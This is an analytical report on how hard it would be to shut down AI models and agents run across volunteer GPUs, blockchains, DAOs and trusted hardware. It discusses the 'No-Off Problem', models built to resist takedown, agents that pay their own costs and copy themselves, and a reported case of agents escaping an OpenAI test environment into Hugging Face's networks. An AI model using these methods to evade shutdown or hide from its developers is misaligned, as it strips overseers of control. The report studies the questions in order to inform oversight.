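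The owner of a machine with too little memory can keep some weights on slower storage and load them as needed, but the model then runs much more slowly. In *Distributed Inference and Fine-tuning of Large Language Models Over The Internet*, Borzunov, Ryabinin and colleagues (2023) calculated that BLOOM would take more than five seconds per token this way, even on ideal hardware. BLOOM is an open model from 2022 that uses all of its 176 billion parameters for every token.

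The best open-weight models of late 2026 are some months behind the best closed ones, and those that fit on a home computer are further behind. In August 2025 the research group Epoch AI estimated that the best model for a single gaming graphics card matched the best models of six to twelve months earlier on standard benchmarks, which may overstate small models' abilities. If the lag stays similar, a dangerous ability that appears in a closed model could reach home computers within a year or two.

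Someone who runs a model on their own machine needs no blockchain, no token and, after the download, no internet connection. From outside, the machine looks like a computer running a game. Hu and Rong call this kind of use invisible to any system that governs AI by controlling computing power. If the authorities find the machine, they can stop it by unplugging it.

One machine can serve many people besides its owner. Lin and Zhang (2026), in *A Compute Center Anyone Can Join*, assume that a card producing 100 tokens a second for one user might produce 1,600 when it handles many requests together. That would be enough for 80 people at 20 tokens a second each. But strangers need an address to connect to, and that address can lead investigators to the owner. This makes a public service fairly easy to find and stop, although private use of the same machine is very hard to detect.

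### Splitting a model between volunteers

People whose computers are too small for a model can combine them to run it. A language model is a stack of layers, each of which turns one list of numbers into another. In pipeline splitting, the first machine runs the first few layers and sends its result to the second machine, which runs the next few, and so on. The last machine's output determines the next token, and the process repeats. The weights stay where they are, and the lists sent between machines are small. Borzunov and colleagues give their size as 24 kibibytes per token for a model the size of GPT-3.

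For a single user, the delays between machines limit the speed. Suppose that stage *i* reads *wᵢ* bytes of weights for each token, from memory that delivers *bᵢ* bytes a second, and that its output takes *dᵢ* seconds to reach the next stage. The time per token is then

t ≥ Σᵢ (dᵢ + wᵢ / bᵢ)

where the last delay is the trip back to the start. With eight stages and delays of 50 milliseconds, the network alone takes 0.4 seconds, so the user gets at most 2.5 tokens a second. Reading 16 gigabytes of active weights at a terabyte a second adds only 16 milliseconds, so faster GPUs would barely help. A 500-token answer would take more than three minutes. A model that wrote 5,000 tokens of reasoning first would keep the user waiting for over half an hour.

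This limit assumes that each trip through the machines produces one token. In speculative decoding, a small model guesses several tokens ahead and the large model checks them all in one trip. *Mesh LLM*, the payments company Block's description of its software for pooling GPUs, reports 38 per cent more throughput on code with this method. It works less well on slow connections because every guess adds data to send. *Distributed Generative Inference of LLM at Internet Scales with Multi-Dimensional Communication Optimization* (Chen, Duan and colleagues, 2026) describes a system, BloomBee, that turned speculative decoding off in tests at 500 megabits per second and below.

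Petals, built by Borzunov and colleagues, was the first system to run models of more than 50 billion parameters this way on unreliable machines. Willison (2023) tried it from one of Google's online notebooks and had to download only 8 of BLOOM's 352 gigabytes. With three small GPUs, Petals ran the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 at 2.29 tokens a second. The speed fell to 1.57 when the researchers added a round-trip delay of 100 milliseconds. The extra 0.2 seconds per token matches the formula's prediction for four one-way trips of 50 milliseconds: one from the user to the first machine, two between machines and one back.

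| System | Model | Machines | Measured speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Petals | Llama 2, 70 billion parameters | 3 GPUs, simulated 100 ms round trip | 1.57 tokens a second for one user |
| Petals | BLOOM, 176 billion | 14 servers in Europe and North America | 0.83 tokens a second for one user |
| BloomBee | LLaMA, 30 billion | 3 GPUs, links slowed to 20 megabits a second | 67 tokens a second for 32 requests, or about 2 each |
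| Parallax | Qwen3, 32 billion | 7 gaming GPUs in data centres, about 10 ms apart | up to about 0.4 requests a second |

Later systems focus on the network because communication takes most of the time. Chen and colleagues ran the 30-billion-parameter LLaMA on three GPUs with Petals. Communication took 18 per cent of the time when the GPUs were in a data centre and 57 per cent when they were in Maryland, North Carolina and Pennsylvania. On the slowest links, BloomBee ran 21.6 per cent faster with two GPUs than with three because the data made one fewer trip.

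*Parallax* (Tong, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) describes its machines as volunteer nodes, but they were seven GPUs rented in data centres, with short network delays between them. The results are therefore better evidence about rented machines than about home computers.

Two tokens a second is too slow for conversation but fast enough for summarising documents overnight, which is the kind of work Chen and colleagues have in mind. Volunteers could keep a large model available after every company stopped offering it, but most users would probably switch to a smaller one that answered at normal speed.

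Mesh LLM also runs a model on one machine whenever the model fits. When it splits a model across several machines, it excludes any with a round-trip delay of more than 80 milliseconds. This limit keeps delays tolerable but roughly confines each group of machines to one continent, where a few governments acting together could reach all of them.

### When volunteers leave

Home computers go to sleep, lose their connection or restart for updates. When a machine leaves, its cache is lost, so the system needs a way to continue without starting the answer again. In Petals, the user's software keeps a copy of everything it has sent to each stage and can send it to a replacement machine.

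Borzunov and colleagues tested how Petals handles failures, using a small version of BLOOM and answers of 1,024 tokens. When one transfer in a thousand failed, Petals slowed from 10.7 to 7.8 tokens a second, while a system that restarted after each failure produced only 0.5. With one failure in a hundred, Petals still produced 2.2 tokens a second, and the other system did not finish within an hour. *Towards Distributed Inference of LLMs on a P2P Network* (2026) describes a design in which another machine can answer the request without the lost cache, but has to reprocess the text first.

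The system also needs another machine with the same layers. If every computer is online 90 per cent of the time, independently of the others, a model split into sixteen stages with one computer per stage would be complete only 19 per cent of the time. Two computers per stage would raise this to 85 per cent, and three to 98 per cent. If sixteen computers each held a whole smaller model, at least one would almost always be online. Lin and Zhang use the same 90 per cent figure for home machines but warn that real failures tend to happen together.

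Petals, Parallax and Mesh LLM all reassign machines when part of a model goes missing. Mesh LLM's spare machines detect within about 60 seconds that a model has lost its last server. A spare machine can take over only if it can get the missing weights from a hub, a storage network or its own disk. Public weights are easy to get, so a group can recover from losing most of its machines if the rest have time to reorganise.

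### Renting GPUs from strangers

Running a large model at normal speed requires several GPUs close together, and most people would have to rent them. Chen and colleagues use a price of $0.56 an hour for one RTX 5090. At that price, sixteen of them, enough to hold the weights of Kimi-K2.5, would cost about $9 an hour, or $6,500 a month.

Several markets let customers pay for computing in cryptocurrency. On Akash, a customer describes a job and GPU owners bid to run it. io.net combines machines from many suppliers into larger groups. Render began with 3D graphics and now also offers its GPUs for AI. Bittensor is divided into subnets for different tasks, and in each one validators score the answers of competing machines and reward the best with its TAO token. As in most of the projects that Mafrur reviewed, the AI runs outside the blockchain, so users have to trust the machines' owners.

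The owners of these machines can refuse work. An Akash provider can decline a job by not bidding on it, and a Bittensor miner chooses which subnet to join. In Lin and Zhang's proposed Open Inference Market, each owner signs a list of the models they are willing to run. Sealed hardware can prevent an owner from seeing what a customer is doing, but the owner can still switch the machine off. A banned model would therefore need owners who were willing to run it despite the law, or who didn't know what they were running.

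The number of independent owners is hard to establish. Suppliers range from gamers with one card to companies with whole data centres. io.net has also drawn on machines from other networks, including Render, so adding up the networks' totals can count the same GPU twice. Rewards for registering hardware also attract fraud, and in 2024 io.net had to block large numbers of fake GPUs. Even a network that lists many machines in many countries may depend on a few companies, which are easier to find than hobbyists and have more to lose. The GPUs best suited to the largest models are mostly in data centres.

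Mafrur's April 2025 review concludes that these networks have far less total capacity than the large cloud companies and are far less efficient. It also describes how networks have trouble getting started, because customers wait for good services and suppliers wait for customers. DeepBrain Chain, one of the first blockchain markets for GPUs, struggled to grow in competition with newer networks.

Lin and Zhang's figures show how much owners depend on steady demand. At the prices of BeeNet, an early version of their market, an owner earns 5.6 cents per million tokens. A 350-watt card that serves one user at a time uses 7.8 cents of electricity to produce that many tokens, at 8 cents per kilowatt-hour, so the owner loses money. If the card handles enough requests at once to reach 400 tokens a second, the electricity costs 1.9 cents. At 30 cents per kilowatt-hour, a common price for European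 households, the electricity would cost 7.3 cents even at that speed, and the owner would still lose money.

A ban could therefore reduce the number of machines running the model without anyone seizing one. If it drove away enough customers, the remaining requests would no longer use the graphics cards' full capacity, and owners would have a reason to switch to a legal model with more users. A committed group could pay owners to stay, but someone would have to keep funding the payments.

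The Open Inference Market also begins with several points of control. A gateway assigns the jobs, a relay connects home computers to it, and a settler releases the payments. Lin and Zhang allow one operator to hold several of these roles at first and plan to hand them over in stages. They argue that a useful service needs someone accountable for it at the start. That is sensible for a new business, but until the handover, an order to the operator could stop the whole market.

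### The "No-Off Problem"

Long (2024), in *Protocol Learning, Decentralized Frontier Risk and the No-Off Problem*, considers networks whose members contribute computing power to train and run a model and receive a share of it in return. Long works at Pluralis Research, a company developing such systems, and regards the No-Off Problem as their main risk. The problem is that nobody can halt the model alone, because it keeps running as long as enough machines stay online to hold it. If the model earns money, members will be reluctant to leave. A model capable of influencing people might also recruit new members.

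A split model stops as soon as any one stage has no machine left. The authorities would therefore need to remove only the machines that held one stage, whereas Long writes that all participants would have to withdraw within a short time. Stopping the model would still be difficult, because the authorities might not know which machines to remove, and other members could take over the stage if they had its weights.

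Long considers an emergency measure in which outsiders join the network and ruin a training run by submitting bad results. This would be expensive, and it would fail if the network could check every contribution with little computation. In that case, Long suggests, physically disrupting communications might be the only option left. Ruining a training run would also not stop a model that had already been trained.

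Despite this, Long argues that decentralised training would reduce risk overall. Companies and countries are racing to build the strongest model, which tempts them to neglect safety. If a shared network could train larger models than any of them could alone, they would do better to join it, and smaller countries could own part of the result. The data and methods would be public, so people could look for hidden flaws. And if no member could take the complete weights away, nobody could secretly remove the model's safeguards.

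The argument about racing is the weakest, because rival networks could compete for members as companies compete for customers. Publishing the training data would help outside researchers, but Long goes too far in claiming that it would eliminate the risk of poisoned models. Billions of pages can hide a deliberate flaw, and a model can learn dangerous behaviour that no single page reveals. The argument about safeguards is stronger, since anyone with a copy of an ordinary open model can remove its safeguards, but it depends on the network's members voting responsibly even though they profit when people use the model.

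Long's argument also depends on such networks growing very large, and the evidence for that is Bitcoin, whose miners used an average of 17 gigawatts in 2022. That is about 70 times the power drawn by 350,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, the number Meta planned to own by the end of 2024. But Bitcoin's specialised machines can't train AI models, so the comparison shows that payments can attract a huge amount of hardware, not that they would attract enough GPUs. Hu and Rong's largest example of a model trained by strangers over the internet, Covenant-72B, has 72 billion parameters, less than a tenth as many as Kimi-K2.5.

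### Models that nobody holds in full

If members could copy the finished model, they could run it more cheaply elsewhere and keep the income. *Unextractable Protocol Models* (Long, Hewa Koneputugodage and colleagues, 2026) describes a method intended to prevent such copying. Each machine holds one stage of the model, and the stages keep changing so that those collected at different times don't fit together.

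Suppose, for example, that the first stage multiplies its input by 6 and the second multiplies the result by 2, so that together they multiply by 12. The network picks a random number, say 3, then multiplies the first stage's number by it and divides the second's by it. The stages now multiply by 18 and by ⅔, which still makes 12. But somebody who combines the old first stage with the new second stage gets 6 × ⅔ = 4 instead of 12. The real system does this with large matrices and then discards the random matrix. In the tests, it did this every 30 seconds.

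The method had almost no effect on the output of two small models, with about 0.5 and 1 billion parameters, even after 10,000 changes. It added about 3 per cent to the running time. Someone who gathered mismatched pieces and trained them into a working model would need at least 60 per cent of the computing power needed to train one from scratch. Long and colleagues simulated this on a single machine, so nobody yet knows how well it works between strangers on the internet.

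They warn that the design could help people host harmful services "without fear of takedown or forensic analysis". Investigators who seized one machine would get only a fragment that was soon out of date. The design also creates a new way to lose the model. If every machine with a particular stage went offline for good, nobody would have a complete copy. An old backup of that stage would no longer work with the rest of the model, so the remaining members would have to retrain the missing part.

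Suppose that such a model has 20 stages with three machines each, and that every machine independently has a 50 per cent chance of vanishing for good at the same moment. At least one stage would be lost 93 per cent of the time. Ten machines per stage would cut this to about 2 per cent, but extra copies make the model easier to steal. Long and colleagues estimate the chance that an attacker collects a matching set as

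(T − 2)(3pR)^S

where *T* is the number of time steps, *p* the attacker's share of the machines, *R* the number of copies of each stage and *S* the number of stages. With 20 stages, doubling the copies multiplies this estimate by about a million, as long as it remains small. A thief who succeeded would have an ordinary file that anyone could copy.

An Unextractable Protocol Model survives only while its network runs without a break, so shutting down a service built on one could also erase the model. However, the network's members are harder to inspect.

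OML (open, monetisable and loyal) divides a model differently. Cheng (2025) presents it as a way for developers to publish a model and still charge for each use. Users would run most of the model on their own computers but need the owner's permission for every input. The owner would keep a small, essential part of the computation that issues the permissions.

If this worked, the owner could disable every copy by refusing permission, and a government could order the owner to do so. If the owner went bankrupt or lost the key, every copy would stop working by accident. Cheng suggests moving the essential part into a smart contract or dividing it among several parties, so that no single failure could stop the model. Whoever controlled the contract could then shut the model down, but if the contract could not be changed, nobody could.

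No current version of OML does this well. Cheng shows that perfect protection is impossible, because a user who can make unlimited authorised requests can eventually reconstruct what the model does. Running the whole model in encrypted form takes about 1,000 times as much computation. The practical version, OML 1.0, trains the model to give secret answers to secret questions, so that the owner can recognise an unlicensed copy. These question-and-answer pairs are called fingerprints, and researchers put 24,576 of them into a version of Llama with 8 billion parameters. Fingerprints help the owner prove misuse afterwards but don't let the owner withdraw access, so an OML 1.0 model is as hard to shut down as any other open-weight model.

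### What happened when China banned Bitcoin mining

In 2021, China forced Bitcoin, a large decentralised network, to move many of its machines. Miners in China supplied almost half of the network's computing power early that year. The authorities ordered them to close in May and June, and by early July the network's total power had fallen by about half. Miners sold their machines or shipped them to the United States, Kazakhstan and other countries, and by December the total was back to its earlier level. The Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance estimated that by September, despite the ban, more than a fifth of the world's Bitcoin mining was again in China.

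Bitcoin kept working throughout. Miners compete to solve a puzzle, and blocks appeared more slowly for a few weeks until the software made the puzzle easier to match the remaining computing power. An AI service has no such adjustment. If it loses half its GPUs, it can answer roughly half as many requests, and if the model is split into stages across machines, losing a whole stage means it can't answer any.

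A ban on one AI model would meet less resistance from hardware owners than the ban on Bitcoin mining did. A Bitcoin mining machine can do almost nothing but mine, so after the ban its owner had to move it, sell it or write it off. The owner of a GPU can stop running a banned model and rent the machine to another customer the same day. GPUs would also be harder to move abroad, because the United States restricts exports of the most advanced AI chips, and the largest GPU servers need special cooling and power supplies.

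But an AI service can move without its hardware. At one gigabit per second, a new host can download 500 gigabytes of weights in just over an hour and run them on GPUs already there. One copy of Kimi-K2.5 needs at most a few dozen gaming cards, while Bitcoin's miners had to relocate huge numbers of machines. A national ban would probably push a popular model abroad much faster than the mining ban pushed out the miners. The miners recovered because other countries let them in, and a banned model would likewise need a country that allowed people to run it, or at least did not look for them.

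## Who controls the contract: keys, votes, payments and validators

The GPUs that run a model can change daily, but the contract that pays their owners stays at one address on one blockchain. The contract's code may let someone stop it. If it doesn't, others may still be able to cut the contract off from its users, its money or the blockchain.

### Contracts that somebody can change

On Ethereum, nobody can edit a contract's code once its author has deployed it. This makes mistakes permanent, so developers have invented many workarounds, which *A Comprehensive Survey of Upgradeable Smart Contract Patterns* (2023) catalogues. The usual method, as *USCSA* (2025) explains, splits a service into two contracts. Users send their requests to a proxy, which holds the money and the records. The proxy stores the address of a second contract, the logic contract, and runs the code at that address. To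 upgrade the service, somebody deploys a new logic contract and changes the stored address. Users continue to use the same proxy and keep their balances.

Anyone who can change the address stored in the proxy can also shut the service down by sending one transaction that points the proxy to code that rejects every request.

A contract without a proxy can still have an owner. Its code may let one account pause it, set its fees or change the CID of the model it offers. A model service has a good reason to keep that last power, because it needs it to offer newer models. So even when a contract's code is immutable, someone may still control it, depending on which functions the owner can call.

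Estimates of how many contracts are proxies vary widely. *A Large-Scale Exploratory Study on the Proxy Pattern in Ethereum* (2025) puts the share at 14.2 per cent of about 50 million contracts in September 2022, while *Proxion* (2024) puts it at 54.2 per cent in October 2023. Part of the gap arises because Proxion also finds proxies that have no published code and no past transactions. But most proxies are not upgradeable, and many are cheap copies that point permanently to one logic contract. *Immutable in Principle, Upgradeable by Design* (2024) counts upgradeable proxies separately and puts them at 3 per cent of 44 million contracts, which is probably the best estimate available. *The Dark Side of Upgrades* (2025) examined 830,387 upgradeable contracts on Ethereum and BNB Smart Chain and found that only about a tenth had ever changed.

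The 3 per cent figure counts all contracts equally, whether they are barely used or hold a large sum. *Securing Elliptic Curve Cryptocurrencies against Quantum Vulnerabilities* (2026) examines the 500 contracts with the most ether and finds that those under an administrator's key hold about 2.5 million ether. It identifies these contracts by searching their logs for signs of an owner. One of those signs also appears when an owner gives up control, so the total may include some contracts that nobody can change any more.

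Many projects divide control among several people with a multisig, a wallet that acts only when enough holders sign, such as five of nine. An authority that could identify and compel five of them could close the service. If five lost their keys, nobody could close it. Hu and Rong place multisigs and DAO votes in the middle of a range that runs from a single owner to a system with no override.

### How a DAO would switch a model off

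If the members of a DAO want to pause a model service they control, their decision will usually go through the steps described in *Systematizing DAO Governance* (Madhwal, Lebedev and colleagues, 2026).

Somebody first raises the idea on a forum, where moderators and well-known members influence whether it advances. A member then submits a formal proposal containing the exact instruction for the contract, in this case a call to its pause function. Most DAOs accept proposals only from members who control a minimum number of votes. Token holders then vote directly or through a delegate, who receives their votes but not their tokens.

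When voting closes, the contract checks whether enough votes were cast to meet the quorum and whether enough of them were in favour. A successful proposal then waits in a queue, called a timelock, so that people can inspect the instruction before it takes effect. After the delay, a final transaction carries out the instruction.

Compound, a lending service whose voting contract many DAOs have copied, has long given a proposal about two days before the vote, three days of voting and two days in the queue. A week is far too slow for an emergency, so some DAOs also have a guardian or security council, usually a small multisig, that can pause the service immediately. This also gives the authorities a short list of people to approach.

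### Who casts the votes

Few token holders vote. Madhwal and colleagues measured 54 DAOs on 5 October 2026, and in the median one, recent votes had drawn 4.3 per cent of all tokens. Delegation concentrates power further. The largest delegate typically held about 42 per cent of the delegated votes, and the ten largest held about 98 per cent. Of the 38 DAOs where the delegated votes could meet the quorum, 24 had a delegate who could meet it alone. (That delegate might still lose the vote.)

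The sample began with 7,864 organisations and shrank because many were tests or duplicates, or had no token with reliable market data. It also leaves out DAOs that vote only off-chain. The data show addresses, not people, so power could be more concentrated than it looks if one person controls several delegates.

*On the Centralization of Governance Power in Decentralized Autonomous Organizations* (Pahari, Chandrasekaran and colleagues, 2026) examines 48 DAOs with large treasuries and gives some reasons for the low turnout. In 36 of them, holders must register before they can vote, and on average only 21 per cent of the eligible tokens were registered. Many of the unregistered tokens were on exchanges, where customers usually can't vote with them.

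Some DAOs also require voters to lock up their tokens for up to four years. Holders who don't want to wait hand their tokens to an intermediary, which locks them, passes on most of the income and keeps the votes. One intermediary, Convex, controls 53 per cent of the votes in Curve, a large exchange run by contracts. Another, Aura, controls 65 per cent in Balancer, a similar exchange. A project's founders and developers can also hold a majority. According to research described in *Slaying the Dragon* (2025), a project's own contributors could on average decide votes alone in 7.54 per cent of 872 DAOs.

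A service governed by thousands of token holders may therefore have one or two points of control, though an authority would still have to find out who controls the addresses.

### Bought votes and absent voters

Low turnout also makes control cheap to buy. If a DAO has issued 100 million tokens worth 20 cents each, holders of about 4.3 million tokens vote at the median turnout. An opponent could outvote all of them by buying slightly more than that number from holders who never vote, for about $860,000. The contract would count the votes the same way whether the buyer was a thief after the treasury or a government that wanted the model switched off.

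In practice the purchases would push up the price, and an alarming proposal can bring out people who don't normally vote. Pahari and colleagues report that Indexed Finance nearly lost its treasury to a proposal that few members had noticed. One member raised the alarm, and others voted it down at the last minute. In 10 of the 28 attacks on DAOs in a study that Pahari and colleagues cite, attackers took the treasury using tokens bought on the open market. None of the DAOs that lock up voters' tokens had been attacked this way, because the attacker would be stuck with tokens that the attack had made worthless.

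An attacker took control of Tornado Cash's own DAO by a different method in May 2023. The attacker submitted a proposal, saying it followed the same logic as an earlier one that had passed, and members approved it. The attacker then replaced the approved program with another at the same address, and the new program credited the attacker with 1.2 million votes. This exceeded the roughly 700,000 genuine votes, so the attacker could pass any proposal. After selling some of the DAO's tokens, the attacker used this majority within a week to pass a proposal that gave control back. An upgrade to Ethereum in March 2024 made this kind of replacement impossible.

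The attacker never gained control of the money in Tornado Cash's main pools, because in 2020 the developers had given up the ability to change those contracts. A model service could follow the same design, with a payment contract that nobody can change and a DAO that controls only the treasury and the list of recommended models. An opponent who captured the DAO could spend the treasury and confuse users, but machine owners could still collect fees from the payment contract.

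Voting can also stop working as a means of control. In 11 of the 54 DAOs that Madhwal and colleagues measured, the quorum was higher than the total number of delegated votes, so no proposal could pass, and 29 of the 54 had not completed a vote in the previous year. *Agent Inheritance Protocol* describes a scenario in which agents outlive a DAO that "dissolves into apathy", and these figures suggest that such apathy is common. Hu and Rong write that a DAO keeps at least the possibility of collective human override. In principle it does, since holders could delegate their votes again, but somebody would have to find them and persuade them to act.

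### Websites and node companies

People usually use a contract through a website, where they connect a wallet program and click a button. The website's owner can remove that button. In July 2021 Uniswap Labs, which runs the best-known website for trading on Ethereum, removed about 100 tokens from the site. People could still trade those tokens through the same contracts by using another site.

A model service could survive the loss of its website in the same way. Its interface is a small set of files that supporters can host elsewhere, including on IPFS, and other programs can call the contract without any website. But many casual users would leave, and some would end up on fraudulent copies.

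The website or wallet then has to reach the blockchain. Most send their requests through companies such as Infura and Alchemy, which run Ethereum nodes for others. In November 2020 Infura's nodes were running outdated software and stopped following the correct chain. Some exchanges suspended withdrawals and many wallets stopped working properly, although Ethereum itself kept adding blocks. These companies can also refuse particular requests, as both did with requests involving Tornado Cash when the United States sanctioned it in August 2022.

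Users can switch to another node company by changing a setting, or run their own node on a good home computer with a few terabytes of fast storage. The machine owners who serve the model are likely to run their own nodes, since their income depends on it. Losing every node company would therefore hurt the service mainly by driving away customers.

### Stablecoins and exchanges

A stablecoin is a token that a company promises to exchange for a fixed amount of ordinary money, usually one dollar. Services prefer to charge in stablecoins because ether's price moves so much. But the companies that issue the two largest, Tether and Circle, can freeze their own tokens at any address. Tether has frozen tokens worth billions of dollars, and Circle froze about $75,000 at Tornado Cash's addresses almost as soon as the sanctions began.

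A freeze could do more damage to a model service than the loss of its website. If the payment contract holds customers' fees and machine owners' deposits in Circle's USDC, one order to Circle would lock up all of it, including the money of people who had done nothing wrong. If the contract also accepts ether, which has no issuer, customers could pay in that instead. If it accepts only USDC and nobody can change it, the service would have to move to a new contract, so immutability makes this kind of shutdown easier.

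A project that charges in its own token, as Eternal AI does, avoids Circle and Tether but depends more on exchanges. GPU owners need somewhere to sell the token, and large exchanges can refuse to list it. When Binance, the largest exchange, announced in February 2024 that it would drop Monero, a currency designed to hide who pays whom, Monero's price fell by about a third within a day. Monero kept working, and by the end of the year its price had more than recovered. But it already had many committed users and other places to trade, and a small AI network's token might have neither.

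A model service could probably keep operating if it lost any one of these companies, provided that its contract accepts more than one currency. Losing all of them at once would be much harder to survive, and is also more likely. In August 2022, Circle, Infura and Alchemy all responded to the same sanctions within a few days. *Agent Inheritance Protocol* predicts that ownerless agents will be controlled in this way, which it compares to "quarantine rather than culling".

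### Validators that leave transactions out

Even a user with a private node and plenty of ether needs a validator to put a transaction in a block. Most validators leave the choice of transactions to specialised companies known as builders, which assemble the blocks. Intermediaries known as relays then pass the most profitable block to the validator whose turn it is. More than 90 per cent of validators have adopted this system, and two builders assembled over 80 per cent of blocks in 2024 and 2025, according to *Accountable Transaction Inclusion Lists* (Spiesberger and Hartenstein, 2026).

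After the Tornado Cash sanctions, several relays announced that they would exclude transactions involving sanctioned addresses. Blocks from these relays peaked at 79 per cent of all Ethereum blocks in November 2022, according to MEV Watch data reproduced in *Tax Policy Handbook for Crypto Assets* (2024). This figure is based on the relays' announcements and overstates how much they actually excluded. *Ethereum's Proposer-Builder Separation* (2023) found that all of these relays let some sanctioned transactions through, partly because they were slow to update their lists of sanctioned addresses.

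The sanctioned transactions still went through, but slightly later. *SoK* (2022), a survey of block building, measured a median wait of 14.93 seconds for them and 8.87 seconds for other transactions.

A short calculation shows why the delay was so small. If a fraction *f* of blocks exclude a transaction, and each block is independent of the last, the chance that the transaction is still waiting after *k* blocks is

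fᵏ

If 79 per cent of blocks exclude a transaction, the chance that it is still waiting is about 9 per cent after ten blocks, or two minutes, and about one in 17 billion after a hundred blocks. To keep half of such transactions waiting for an hour, 99.77 per cent of blocks would have to exclude them.

A person waiting for a model's answer would hardly notice a few extra seconds, but deadlines are a bigger problem. Some contracts might confiscate a machine owner's deposit if the owner doesn't post an answer within ten blocks. If 79 per cent of blocks excluded the answers, about one honest owner in eleven would miss that deadline. A service can avoid this by allowing an hour.

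Bribing builders is another way to delay a transaction. A builder who leaves out a transaction loses only the tip its sender attached. Spiesberger and Hartenstein calculate that a bribe of about €0.10 per block, or €30 for an hour, would have been enough to exclude the median transaction in late 2025. They make the deliberately pessimistic assumption that every builder takes any profitable bribe. The sender can make exclusion more expensive by raising the tip, and an opponent of a busy service would have to pay again for every transaction.

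Validators could permanently keep a transaction off the blockchain if a majority of them refused to build on any block that contained it. This didn't happen to Tornado Cash, and it would require open cooperation among the companies and individuals who control more than half of the ether that validators have deposited.

The share of blocks that exclude sanctioned transactions today is uncertain because we lack a figure comparable to the one from 2022. The United States lifted its sanctions on Tornado Cash in March 2025, which removed the main reason for filtering, but other addresses are still on the sanctions list. Spiesberger and Hartenstein found that in September 2025 builders left out an average of 8.3 transactions per block that had offered high enough tips to be included. Their count covers exclusions for any reason, including the builder's profit, so it doesn't show how many were due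 to sanctions.

Ethereum's developers had planned to make exclusion harder with a change called FOCIL. For each block, a committee of validators would have listed waiting transactions, and other validators would have rejected a block that left them out. On 3 December 2026 the developers agreed to drop FOCIL from the Hegotá upgrade, due in 2027, according to Basis Desk's *Ethereum Core Devs Drop FOCIL from Hegotá Fork* (2026). They considered it too complex and not ready, and wanted to concentrate on signatures that quantum computers can't forge. The decision still needed formal approval the following week, but the proposal's champions had withdrawn it and all six teams that write the relevant software agreed.

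FOCIL might not have stopped a determined opponent. Spiesberger and Hartenstein estimate that bribing the entire committee would cost less than €2 per block, because members lose nothing by leaving a transaction off their lists. Under their alternative, builders would have to publish every transaction they excluded, and the next builder would have to include those transactions or lose the whole reward for the block. They calculate that delaying a transaction for a long time would then cost about ten times as much as under earlier proposals.

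Other chains give builders even more control. *MEV in Binance Builder* (2026) reports that only approved builders may submit blocks on BNB Smart Chain. An authority that wanted to exclude a model's contract there could contact the companies on the approved list.

### The 2016 fork

Ethereum's community once overrode a contract. The DAO, an investment fund that ran as a contract and gave later DAOs their name, collected about 14 per cent of all ether in the spring of 2016. Its code sent out withdrawals before it reduced the user's balance, and on 17 June an attacker exploited this to withdraw the same money repeatedly. The attacker took more than $60 million, according to *USCSA*.

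The contract's rules kept the stolen ether in place for several weeks, which gave the community time to respond. Developers first proposed that miners, who then did the work of today's validators, should ignore any transaction that moved the money. They dropped this plan after researchers showed that attackers could use it to clog the network. The next plan was to change the record itself, using new versions of Ethereum's software that would move the ether to a contract from which The DAO's investors could reclaim it. In an informal poll weighted by voters' ether holdings, 87 per cent of votes favoured the change, but the votes represented only about 5.5 per cent of all ether.

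On 20 July most miners switched to the new software, and the investors got their money back. A minority refused and continued the old chain under the name Ethereum Classic, where the attacker kept the stolen funds. This kind of split is called a fork.

The DAO fork shows that a contract on Ethereum can be stopped. But it took an enormous theft, a delay that happened to keep the stolen money from being moved, new software, the support of most miners and a month of argument. Many of the people who decided on it had invested in The DAO themselves. In November 2017 an accident froze more than 500,000 ether in wallets made by the company Parity, and a proposal to release it by changing the rules again failed.

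A fork aimed at a model service would need the teams that write Ethereum's software to prepare it and most validators to install it. Circle and Tether would have considerable influence, since they can honour their tokens on only one of the two chains after a split. Many Ethereum users would object to removing a contract just because a government disliked it. The model's supporters wouldn't have to win that argument, because while it went on they could put a copy of the contract at a new address or on another chain in an afternoon. The fork would not affect the weights or the GPUs, so the service could start again once its users and machine owners had the new address.

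## AI agents that hold their own funds

The services described so far depend on people to run them or pay for them, and those people can lose interest or get scared. An AI agent might not need them. An agent is a model combined with software that lets it browse the web, run code and send payments. Safety researchers worry most about an agent that holds its own cryptocurrency and rents its own machines, which could keep running after its developer abandoned it, went to prison or died.

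*Self-Sovereign Agent* (Qu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) defines a self-sovereign agent as a persistent AI system that acquires and spends resources to keep itself running, and plans and acts online without continuing human involvement. It must be able to work unsupervised, pay its own costs, move or copy itself between machines, and adapt when conditions change.

An agent can have some of these abilities without the others, so Qu and colleagues describe four levels. A level 1 agent relies on a human sponsor for its accounts and computing, and stops when the sponsor withdraws them. A level 2 agent covers its own costs, but its host can still switch it off, however much money it has. A level 3 agent copies itself to new hosts faster than anyone removes the copies. A level 4 agent can also rewrite its own tools and strategies when platforms change their rules.

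Agents can escape their developer's control without even reaching level 2. *on the loose*, a 2026 essay on the blog Hyperdimensional, describes how agents broke out of an internal testing environment at OpenAI and got into Hugging Face's networks without any human knowing. Their weights stayed on OpenAI's computers throughout, so someone could have cut the power as a last resort.

### How an agent can keep its keys from its developer

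In practice, cryptocurrency belongs to whoever knows the private key, a secret number used to sign payments. A developer who knows an agent's key can empty its wallet. To prevent this, some developers have the agent's software generate the key inside a trusted execution environment (TEE), an isolated area of a processor. The processor encrypts everything this area writes to memory, so the operating system and the machine's administrator can't read it. Intel and AMD build TEEs into server processors, and Nvidia builds them into its recent data-centre GPUs.

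Outsiders can check which program is running in a TEE through remote attestation. The processor hashes the program it has loaded and signs the hash with a key that the chip's manufacturer has certified. Anyone can then verify the signature and compare the hash with that of the published code. A match shows that the published code is running, but not that it makes good decisions.

tee_hee_he, an agent launched in 2024, worked this way. According to *Internalising the Identity Primitive* (2026), a TEE held the credentials for its X account and its Ethereum wallet, so no developer could act in its name during the experiment. The developers also set a time after which they could recover access.

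### Who can still stop a sealed agent

*Sovereign Agents* (Hu and Rong, 2026) argues that nobody may be able to carry out an order to terminate an agent like this, because of "architectural impossibility". It points out that a TEE's manufacturer can't reach into it remotely. Manufacturers do design TEEs this way, but an opponent can stop an agent without reading its secrets.

If the machine's owner turns it off, the TEE loses what is in its memory, and usually only the same processor can decrypt a backup on the machine's disk. To survive the loss of a machine, an agent needs a copy of its keys elsewhere, for example with a service that releases them to any TEE whose attestation shows that it is running the right program. Anyone who can change that service's rules can stop it from releasing the keys.

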